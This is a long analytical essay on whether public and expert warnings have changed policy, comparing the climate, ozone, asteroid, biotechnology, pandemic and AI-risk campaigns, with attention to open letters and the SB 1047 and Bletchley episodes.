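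The best evidence that the strikes affected politics comes from Germany. Marc Fabel and colleagues estimated local participation from mobile phone data and found that the Green Party gained more votes where more young people had taken part. Chancellor Angela Merkel said in July 2019 that Thunberg and the strikers had driven her government to move faster. The government agreed on a package of climate measures on 20 September, the day of the largest German strikes, and parliament made emissions targets binding that December. But Merkel had reasons to flatter young voters, and the government needed a new plan anyway because Germany was already going to miss its 2020 target. The strikers thought the package was far too weak.

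Britain is a weaker case. Thunberg spoke in Parliament in April 2019, and two months later Britain adopted a binding target of net zero emissions by 2050. But ministers had asked their official advisers in October 2018 to study such a target, after an IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming and before many people outside Sweden had heard of her. The school strikes may have made the decision easier without starting the process.

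Neither campaigner has had a detectable effect on world emissions. Emissions fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic and had passed their 2019 level by 2022. But world emissions are a very demanding test of any individual's influence, because even a successful campaign in Germany would barely change the total.

### Cheap substitutes and party signals

Cost explains much of the difference between the two cases. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein contrasts this with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. The climate figures give a fair idea of what American politicians believed at the time, though they depend heavily on how economists value future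 damage, and later estimates of the harm are much higher. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined in, so it did not have to trust others to make cuts too.

The number of producers also mattered, mainly because it affected who could profit from a change. Only five American companies made CFCs, and DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies could also make the substitutes, so regulation gave them a new market, and they stopped resisting once they had those products to sell. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and a coal company could not easily switch to making solar panels. Weart adds that the fossil fuel industry was a larger and better organised opponent than any that campaigners against nuclear weapons had faced. The CFC and fossil fuel industries both paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science,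 so organised opposition alone does not explain why one treaty succeeded.

The ozone threat was easier to picture than global warming, but this only partly explains the faster action. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2000 that the ozone hole caught on because people could imagine a shield with a hole in it that let in deadly rays. Global warming offered no image as simple. In *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees similarly writes that a "slow-motion catastrophe" does not engage the public or politicians, and he advises scientists to enlist charismatic individuals and the media to spread their message. But Americans gave up aerosols a decade before anybody had seen an ozone hole, and their boycott depended more on the product being familiar than on a frightening image. Years of pictures of floods and burning towns have also not produced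 a climate treaty that works as well as the Montreal Protocol.

Signals from politicians explain less about the 1990s than about later years. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in 1988, under a Republican president. In 1997 it voted 95 to none against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Fear of the cost and of foreign competition can explain that unanimous vote, but party division can't.

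Public opinion on climate change divided by party later. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with an automated analysis of news coverage. It found that scepticism about climate science tended to follow what party leaders said, and was more strongly associated with messages from Democrats than with those from Republicans. Many Republicans apparently took Democratic support for something as a reason to oppose it. An experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that such messages cause scepticism.

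This would make Gore a risky messenger, however well he knew the subject, although the study did not isolate his effect. Rising scepticism might also change what politicians say. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, addresses that problem by comparing periods and countries and running an experiment. He found that conservatives' doubts about climate change depended strongly on what politicians and commentators were saying, while their doubts about evolution did not. If religion or a general distrust of science were the main cause, the two kinds of doubt should have been more alike.

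Politicians respond to events as well. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that the climate agenda changed in response to news stories and outside events "both for better and for worse". Scientists cannot choose which party takes up their warning, but Gore's experience suggests that they would be sensible to recruit allies from both parties early.

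Cost and substitutes therefore best explain why the ozone treaty came so quickly, while party signals help explain why American climate policy later became so unstable. Congress passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, without any Republican votes. In 2025 a Republican Congress repealed or shortened many of the law's tax credits.

### Climate policy in 2026

In January 2026 the United States left the 2015 Paris climate agreement for the second time, and President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC. In February the EPA repealed the legal basis for most federal limits on greenhouse gases, its finding that they endanger public health.

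International cooperation has also weakened elsewhere. In October 2026 countries failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). A temporary breach of the 1.5 °C limit governments set in Paris is now "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026). In an interview with Ochert for *A warm weather warning*, Rowland had already worried that governments would need another environmental crisis before they acted again.

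The gains are mostly in technology and the laws that supported it. Solar panels cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010, partly because German subsidies created an early market and Chinese factories then expanded production. In the first half of 2025, renewables generated more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time. European Union negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a binding 90 percent cut in net emissions by 2040, though member states may count some foreign carbon credits towards it. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

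Climate campaigners now have something closer to what ozone campaigners had in 1975, a substitute that is often cheaper than the product it replaces. It is still less convenient than a pump spray because it needs power lines, storage and new vehicles.

The ozone treaty has also become a climate measure. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and so are the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many of them. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the amendment and more efficient cooling could together avoid up to 1 °C of warming by 2100. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on a $695 million package to help developing countries comply over the next three years.

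## Do warnings through expert channels do better than public ones?

Expert channels probably did more than the aerosol boycott to bring about the 1987 ozone treaty, so scientists might do better to take their warnings straight to committees, journals and officials. Asteroids are a good test because scientists have warned about them through both expert and public channels for more than forty years, no industry profits from the danger, and NASA's spending roughly measures the response. Biologists offer a different comparison because they have twice warned about experiments that they could decline to do.

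### Asteroid reports, 1980–98

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. The following summer NASA gathered astronomers, engineers and weapons experts at Snowmass, Colorado, to discuss whether an impact could threaten civilisation. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part, recalls in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that the group drafted a 90-page report that NASA never released. He interviewed those involved and found that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Some people had suspected instead that NASA buried it because it discussed using nuclear explosives against asteroids.

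Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison described the Snowmass conclusions in a popular book in 1989, the year an asteroid passed fairly close to Earth and made headlines. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff that June. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for Representative George Brown and kept the subject before Congress for years. The professional society of aerospace engineers also lobbied, and in 1990 a House committee directed NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. Publicity therefore played some part in reopening the expert channel.

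The first study, the Spaceguard report of 1992, called for six new telescopes to find 90 percent of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide within 25 years. They would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA printed few copies and issued no press release. Wesley Huntress, who ran its planetary programme, thought the search would compete with the basic research he favoured. NASA reportedly set aside $1.5 million for better searches, but less than $500,000 was left by the time it gave out the money.

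The study on deflection did some harm. Its organisers kept the press out of a meeting at Los Alamos where Edward Teller and other supporters of missile defence were prominent. Some participants proposed using missile defence technology against small asteroids that would have burned up harmlessly. Reporters found out anyway, and many people concluded that weapons scientists were looking for new work after the Cold War. Some also suspected that astronomers just wanted telescopes.

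In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. Before the impacts had ended, Congress asked NASA for a survey plan. Shoemaker chaired this committee too, and again he was late, by nearly a year. His plan would have cost about $60 million, much less than the 1992 version. But by then public fascination had faded, and Dawson had lost his position when control of the House changed. The comet had opened a policy window, and scientists had a proposal ready from 1992, but NASA would have had to pay for the survey and advised against starting it because of its budget.

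NASA changed its position on the impact hazard in 1997–98. Its managers added the hazard to the agency's broad aims in May 1997, and its strategic plan included the goal of finding 90 percent of kilometre-wide asteroids within ten years. *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (Chapman 1998) traces that goal to Shoemaker's report. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, an acting director at NASA, arranged for a panel to review the searches in March. Six days before it met, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning the next day.

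The film *Deep Impact* opened on 8 May and *Armageddon* on 1 July. On 21 May, Pilcher told a House subcommittee that NASA had doubled its search budget to $3 million, according to a memorandum by NASA's legislative office (Cherry, 1998, *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids*). NASA had adopted its goal before either film came out. The films may have made the hearing livelier, and Chapman mentioned *Deep Impact* in his testimony, but the false alarm and the earlier committees better explain the extra money.

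This small programme largely succeeded. By 2014 astronomers had found about 95 percent of the kilometre-wide objects near the Earth's orbit, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). They did much of the early searching with Air Force telescopes. An asteroid that size could kill billions of people, so learning that nearly all of them will miss the Earth for the next century removed most of the known danger from them. This is probably the clearest case of an expert request with a numerical target and a deadline reducing the estimated chance of a global catastrophe.

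### NASA's spending since the films

In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target in a law that provided no money to meet it. By 2020, NASA was to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region but not the whole planet.

The table gives NASA's spending on finding and deflecting near-Earth objects, unadjusted for inflation. The 2008–19 figures are from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The 2001 figure is from a congressional hearing document on SpaceRef, and the 2002–07 figure is the auditors' average. A US fiscal year begins the previous October, and the White House settles its budget request months before that, so an event usually takes more than a year to affect spending.

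| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 1998 | 1.4–1.8 a year | Spaceguard report (1992), comet strikes Jupiter (1994) |
| 1998 | 3 | False alarm, *Deep Impact*, *Armageddon* |
| 2001 | 3.5 | |
| 2002–07 | About 4 a year | Congress sets the 140-metre target (2005) |
| 2008 | 3.3 | |
| 2009 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 5.8 | National Research Council report; plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
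| 2011 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | Meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk, Russia |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to move an asteroid into lunar orbit |
| 2015 | 40 | First Asteroid Day |
| 2016 | 50 | |
| 2017 | 60 | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2018 | 76 | |
| 2019 | 157 | Deflection test becomes a full NASA mission |
| 2023 | 137.8 | NASA commits to a space telescope, NEO Surveyor |
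| 2026 | 300 for NEO Surveyor alone | Asteroid 2024 YR4 scare (early 2025) |

The films of 1998 had no visible effect on spending. *Armageddon* earned more worldwide than any other film that year, and Chapman thought few people remained unaware of the threat afterwards. Spending stayed at roughly $3–4 million a year for the next decade, less than NASA headquarters staff spent on travel. The films may have protected a tiny programme from cuts, but it is impossible to tell from the budget whether they did.

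Actual impacts did little better at raising funding. The Chelyabinsk meteor, about 18 metres wide, injured more than 1,000 people in February 2013, and NASA's asteroid budget doubled the next fiscal year. But Dreier points out that the White House had already finalised its request for that increase when the meteor exploded. The next budget, prepared after the explosion, stayed at $40 million.

The case that Asteroid Day moved policy is also weak. Brian May, the Queen guitarist, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, helped found it. Its campaign began in December 2014, when scientists, astronauts and artists signed a declaration calling for astronomers to find 100,000 near-Earth asteroids a year within ten years. The United Nations recognised the day in 2016, but this was symbolic. The White House published its request for a rise to $50 million in February 2015, two months after the declaration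 and before the first Asteroid Day, so the campaign probably came too late to influence it. Between September 2014 and April 2025 astronomers found more than 26,000 near-Earth objects, or about 2,500 a year, a fortieth of the rate the declaration called for.

Dreier argues that the large increases in NASA's asteroid search budget came when asteroids were useful to the agency for other purposes. In 2010 President Obama's administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and chose an asteroid as one of their new destinations. NASA's budget request that year proposed a fivefold increase for asteroid searches, partly because asteroids "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Congress did not provide the full increase until 2012 by Dreier's figures, or 2011 according to NASA's auditors. The doubling in 2014 was linked to a plan to bring a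 small asteroid into lunar orbit for astronauts to visit. NASA later dropped that plan, but the search budget remained in place.

The next increase came largely from the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that deliberately hit an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. Congress began paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART was running out of planetary missions. He is chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which lobbies for space exploration, so he has a professional interest in crediting lobbying over public alarm. NASA's budget documents support his account of the astronaut missions, although agencies also tend to give reasons they expect politicians to like.

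Expert reports also contributed. The 2010 request cited a National Research Council study from earlier that year on what NASA could do with more money. In 2014 NASA's auditors recommended a formal asteroid programme, and officials used this to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In 2020 the auditors recommended that NASA seek money to meet the 140-metre target, and NASA later committed funds to NEO Surveyor. These were requests to a named agency that had to reply, unlike the declaration for Asteroid Day.

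But NASA could still ignore expert advice. It missed the 2020 deadline and had found only about 45 percent of the 140-metre objects by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The auditors note that this was despite public support, congressional direction, several National Academies studies and a national plan. The coordination office still had only one full-time civil servant in May 2025. NASA had never released an independent assessment of the office's problems, and managers had not acted on the office's own reform proposals.

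In January 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose above 1 percent. The asteroid was then thought to be 40 to 90 metres wide. NASA's rules required it to notify other parts of the government and the United Nations. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent in February, before new observations reduced it almost to zero. Astronomers published the odds as they changed, and the case caused much less embarrassment than the false alarm of 1998.

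That spring President Trump's administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent, which worried members of a House committee discussing asteroids, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder to track dangerous asteroids*. The administration still requested $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, and Congress raised this to $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The scare probably helped a little, but NASA had committed to the telescope in 2022, and Congress also rejected most of the cuts to NASA's other science.

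The telescope's 2027 funding also looks fairly safe. A House committee has proposed $283.7 million for it (AGU, 2026). In November 2026 a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, compared with the $18.8 billion the administration wanted (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The auditors expect asteroid funding to fall sharply as work ends on the telescope, which is due to launch by June 2028. Future comparisons may be harder because NASA's 2027 request leaves out what the agency spent in the last completed year (The Planetary Society, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*).

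### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Biologists can sometimes reduce a danger by stopping work, whereas astronomers need a government to pay for telescopes. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Colleagues persuaded the biochemist Paul Berg to postpone an experiment that would have put such genes into bacteria, and in 1973 a group of scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

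In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. There is no well-known case of anyone breaking the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

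They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed equipment and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments at all. In June 1976, less than two years after the scientists published their warning, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into enforceable rules for the researchers it funded. The scientists were asking a fairly small number of laboratories to accept a short delay, and many of those laboratories depended on the same funder.

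The organisers focused the meeting on laboratory accidents and mostly left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and critics objected to these omissions. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. Journalists were present, but nobody represented laboratory cleaners or people who lived near the laboratories.

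A broader agenda might have kept the scientists at Asilomar from reaching any agreement in four days. The accidents people feared have not happened, but the experiments also turned out to be much safer than expected, so Asilomar is a weak test of self-regulation. The scientists also had an interest in setting the rules themselves. Many biologists lobbied against outside control when Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and when Congress considered national bills the following year, none of which passed.

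In December 2024, 38 scientists gave a similar warning about mirror life, saying that mirror bacteria could spread through ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

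A group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts, unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. Some members had been working towards mirror cells. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, gave up that work, which made the warning more credible because she had something to lose.

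Scientists discussed the warning about mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting there, and held conferences on the subject in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. These steps quickly put the subject on institutional agendas, but they don't bind laboratories.

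Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes mirror-image proteins, objects that mirror organisms are a long way off and that broad restrictions could block useful research. Mirror-image drugs, for example, may last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down. The December group supported research on such drugs, so the harder question is which steps toward a mirror cell researchers should not take. A mirror ribosome, which would make a mirror cell's proteins, could help produce drugs but would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror bacterium.

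### Pandemic warnings before 2020

Warnings about pandemics mostly failed through both expert and public channels. In October 2016 more than 900 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. The government kept the report private until 2020, when a newspaper published a leaked copy. According to evidence at the official COVID inquiry, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020.

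American officials ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, travellers brought an influenza virus from China, and it killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and they found that the country could not quickly make enough masks and other equipment. Officials finished a draft report in October, months before COVID arrived, so they had very little time to act on it, while the British government had about three years after its own exercise.

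Both exercises concerned influenza, so acting on every recommendation might have helped less against a coronavirus. British officials had rehearsed for an outbreak of a different coronavirus, MERS, in a smaller exercise in 2016. That exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that became urgent in 2020.

Bill Gates gave the public much the same warning in a TED talk in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He said that a highly infectious virus was more likely than a war to kill over 10 million people in the coming decades. His proposals included a reserve of medical workers, regular exercises and more research on vaccines. Tens of millions of people have watched the talk, but Gates later wrote that about 95 percent of the views came after the COVID pandemic began. The view count therefore doesn't show how much pressure governments felt in 2015.

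Besides warning the public, Gates privately raised the danger of a pandemic with Donald Trump after the 2016 election. In 2017 his foundation helped pay to start the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which later funded early work on COVID vaccines. Other charities and several governments also contributed money, and the Ebola epidemic had made the need obvious. The coalition is probably better evidence of the influence of money than of famous speakers.

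An earlier warning had reached a president, but its effects did not last. George W. Bush read John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza pandemic in the summer of 2005 and that November asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another. As with Clinton and *The Cobra Event*, officials were already worried, this time because a deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia. Congress provided $3.8 billion at first, and the government stockpiled masks. It used many of them in the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them.

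### Quiet influence and its limits

The best argument for expert channels is that they can give officials a precise request to act on. The Spaceguard committee specified the size of asteroid to look for, the percentage to find and the cost, and Berg's letter named the experiments to postpone. Experts can also correct an error before it becomes news. After the 1998 false alarm, astronomers set up a procedure for colleagues to check alarming calculations before anyone announced them. This protects the credibility they would need to warn of a real impact.

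But experts who advise an institution have to work within its priorities. NASA's scientists judged asteroid searches against research they preferred, and the biologists at Asilomar wanted to get back to their experiments. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't see what advice officials have rejected. Few British voters could complain about the results of Exercise Cygnus before 2020, since hardly anyone knew about them. And advisers who fail to persuade officials in private often have no other way to press them, as Niels Bohr found with Churchill.

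Martin Rees, in the preface to the book by Beard and colleagues, argues that politicians have little incentive to deal with distant, global threats "unless there is a clamour from voters". The asteroid case supports him only in part, because the largest budget increases came without such a clamour. In a 2023 Pew survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, but NASA had already missed its deadline by then. Rees could reply that this support was never a clamour, since respondents were choosing among NASA's tasks and few of them are likely to vote on the issue.

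Scientists depend less on officials when they control the dangerous work themselves. Lalitha Sundaram, in a chapter of the same book, criticises the habit of treating science as something that outsiders either govern or leave alone. Researchers also govern science when they choose projects, review grants and train students. The pause of 1974 and Adamala's decision to stop both worked this way.

A voluntary halt works only while everyone who could do the experiment agrees to it. Few laboratories could try to build a mirror bacterium now, but more will be able to as methods for building synthetic cells improve. A single laboratory that refused to stop could then make the others' restraint useless, so the scientists who have given up the work would need funders to withhold money and governments to make the halt binding.

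## Have open letters and famous signatories changed AI policy?

AI researchers are less well placed to pause their own work than the biologists of 1974 were, even though only a few companies can build the most powerful AI systems. These companies compete for customers, staff and enormous investments, and each fears that the others would overtake it if it stopped. Researchers who worry about the technology have therefore tried to influence the whole industry or governments, mostly through open letters and declarations.

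### Hawking, Musk and a research letter

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, so the warning was not part of a planned campaign. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had already called AI "our biggest existential threat". A sceptical blog post, *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), predicted that their names would keep the media busy "for a day or two".

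The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on 11 January 2015. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at first, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Hawking and Musk signed too. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI systems do "what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed 13 outlets that covered the letter.

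Four days after the letter came out, Musk gave $10 million to fund the research it requested, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. But Musk had signed the letter and attended the conference, so he might have given the money anyway. Governments showed less interest. In October 2016 a White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

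### A six-month pause and a single sentence

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The total later passed 30,000. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) stressed that the letter was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of existing products.

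No leading company is known to have met this demand, though compliance would have been easy to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance and that his company was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered a new AI company about two weeks before the letter came out and launched it as xAI that July.

In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied to the pause letter. They said parts of it were alarmist but they shared its main concern. They called for a global summit and for rules on general-purpose models, and the Act that passed in 2024 contains such rules. But EU governments had already proposed covering general-purpose AI in 2022, and the success of ChatGPT would have made it hard to leave out anyway.

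The second statement of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long. The organisers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

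The two texts show a trade-off between attracting signatures and securing commitments. A precise demand loses everyone who objects to any part of it. Altman, who had criticised the pause, could sign the sentence, but it didn't say who should do what, so signatories made no promise they could break. The narrowest demands tend to come from small groups. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising them over risks, The Hill reported. Outsiders can check whether a company has done that.

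The extinction statement probably made the subject more respectable. In March 2023, people at a White House briefing laughed when a reporter quoted a prediction that AI would kill everyone on Earth. When reporters asked about the extinction statement two months later, the press secretary replied seriously that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. The March prediction came from a single writer, whereas the heads of the industry had signed the statement, and organizers collect signatures to give a warning that kind of authority.

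Nobody appears to have isolated the letters' effect on public opinion. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Both letters were published between the two surveys, but most people also first encountered ChatGPT in that period. The share then stayed at about half through 2025, despite further warnings.

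### The road to Bletchley

Campaigners often credit the 2023 statements with the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park that November. British policy did change direction. On 29 March, as newspapers were reporting the call for a pause, the government published a "pro-innovation approach" to AI that proposed no new law for the time being. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

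The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, himself linked his policy to the extinction statement. The day after it appeared, he shared it on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." A week later he announced the summit. In a speech just before the summit opened, he quoted the whole statement, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted it to the European Parliament in September.

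However, Sunak had heard the same warning in private first. On 24 May, six days before the statement, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. All three men then signed the statement, so its most prominent signatories already had the prime minister's attention. Sunak also had political reasons to hold a summit, since he wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after Brexit.

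The funding was also announced earlier, in April, when the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to help Britain build and adopt them. In June it appointed as chairman Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to build such systems. Under him the taskforce turned to testing models for dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The warnings that spring may have changed what the budget was for, though they did not create it.

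The extinction statement therefore very likely gave Sunak a quotation and some protection from ridicule, and it may have hastened the announcement, but it is less likely to have given him the idea. Downing Street papers from late May would show whether officials were already planning a summit when the statement came out. The summit produced mostly symbolic action. The declaration was not binding, companies agreed voluntarily to let governments test their models, and Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The institute, which had staff and a budget, was a more lasting result.

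### Hollywood and California's SB 1047

California provides a better test of celebrity signatures, because the signatories wanted the governor to sign a specific bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio, Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. The legislature passed it in August.

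On 24 September more than 100 people from the film and television industry, including the director J. J. Abrams and the actor Mark Hamill, published a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it five days later. In his veto message he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said a law covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security".

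Newsom had probably made up his mind, or nearly, before the actors wrote. On 17 September he said publicly that he worried about the bill's effect on the industry and that "I can't solve for everything". OpenAI, Google, Meta, several investors and some of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, all opposed the bill. The actors' letter came very late, after Nobel-level scientists had already supported the bill and the state's largest industry had opposed it.

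That same day Newsom signed two other AI bills, which the actors' union had sought, to stop studios from using digital copies of performers without consent. Actors could explain from experience why they needed that protection, and their union had gone on strike over it the year before, but they had only their fame to draw on when it came to catastrophic risk. The two bills also cost AI companies much less than SB 1047 would have, so the comparison isn't perfect.

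After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a different approach. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders. The group's June 2025 report favoured openness about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

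SB 53 is binding but narrower. According to 404 Media, it requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols. The Decoder reports that it also protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic publicly backed it.

The new law owed more to Wiener's persistence and the expert report than to the actors' appeals. Publicity for SB 1047 may have made it awkward for Newsom to do nothing afterwards, and the campaign's failure showed Wiener which provisions to drop. Drafts and letters from the governor's office could show whether anyone there mentioned the actors. The law's whistleblower protection closely matches what the 13 employees had wanted, but SB 1047 already included such protection four months before they wrote.

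### From prohibition to pacing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost any mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. According to Gizmodo, signatories included Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Pope's adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Hinton, Bengio and many other scientists also signed, but no chief executive of a leading AI company did.

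This coalition avoided Al Gore's problem, since nobody could easily call it a project of one party. The famous signatories also attracted attention, although much of it went to them personally. The headline of one news agency report, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), named no AI scientist. According to the Future of Life Institute, the statement had about 32,000 signatures from the general public within two days and has since passed 134,000.

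The organisers' poll found that 64 percent of Americans agreed with their position, while 5 percent supported the status quo. This shows clear support, but it doesn't measure how many people would base their vote on the issue. No government has adopted the prohibition. Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, predicted that the call would probably come to nothing and asked how anyone would measure the consensus it required. To write the demand into law, an official would first have to decide whose agreement counts.

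*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, relied more on organisations than on individuals. More than 40 groups endorsed its call to keep humans in charge of AI, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Unlike most celebrities, such groups have members they can mobilise after the news coverage ends. There is no good evidence yet that the declaration has changed a law.

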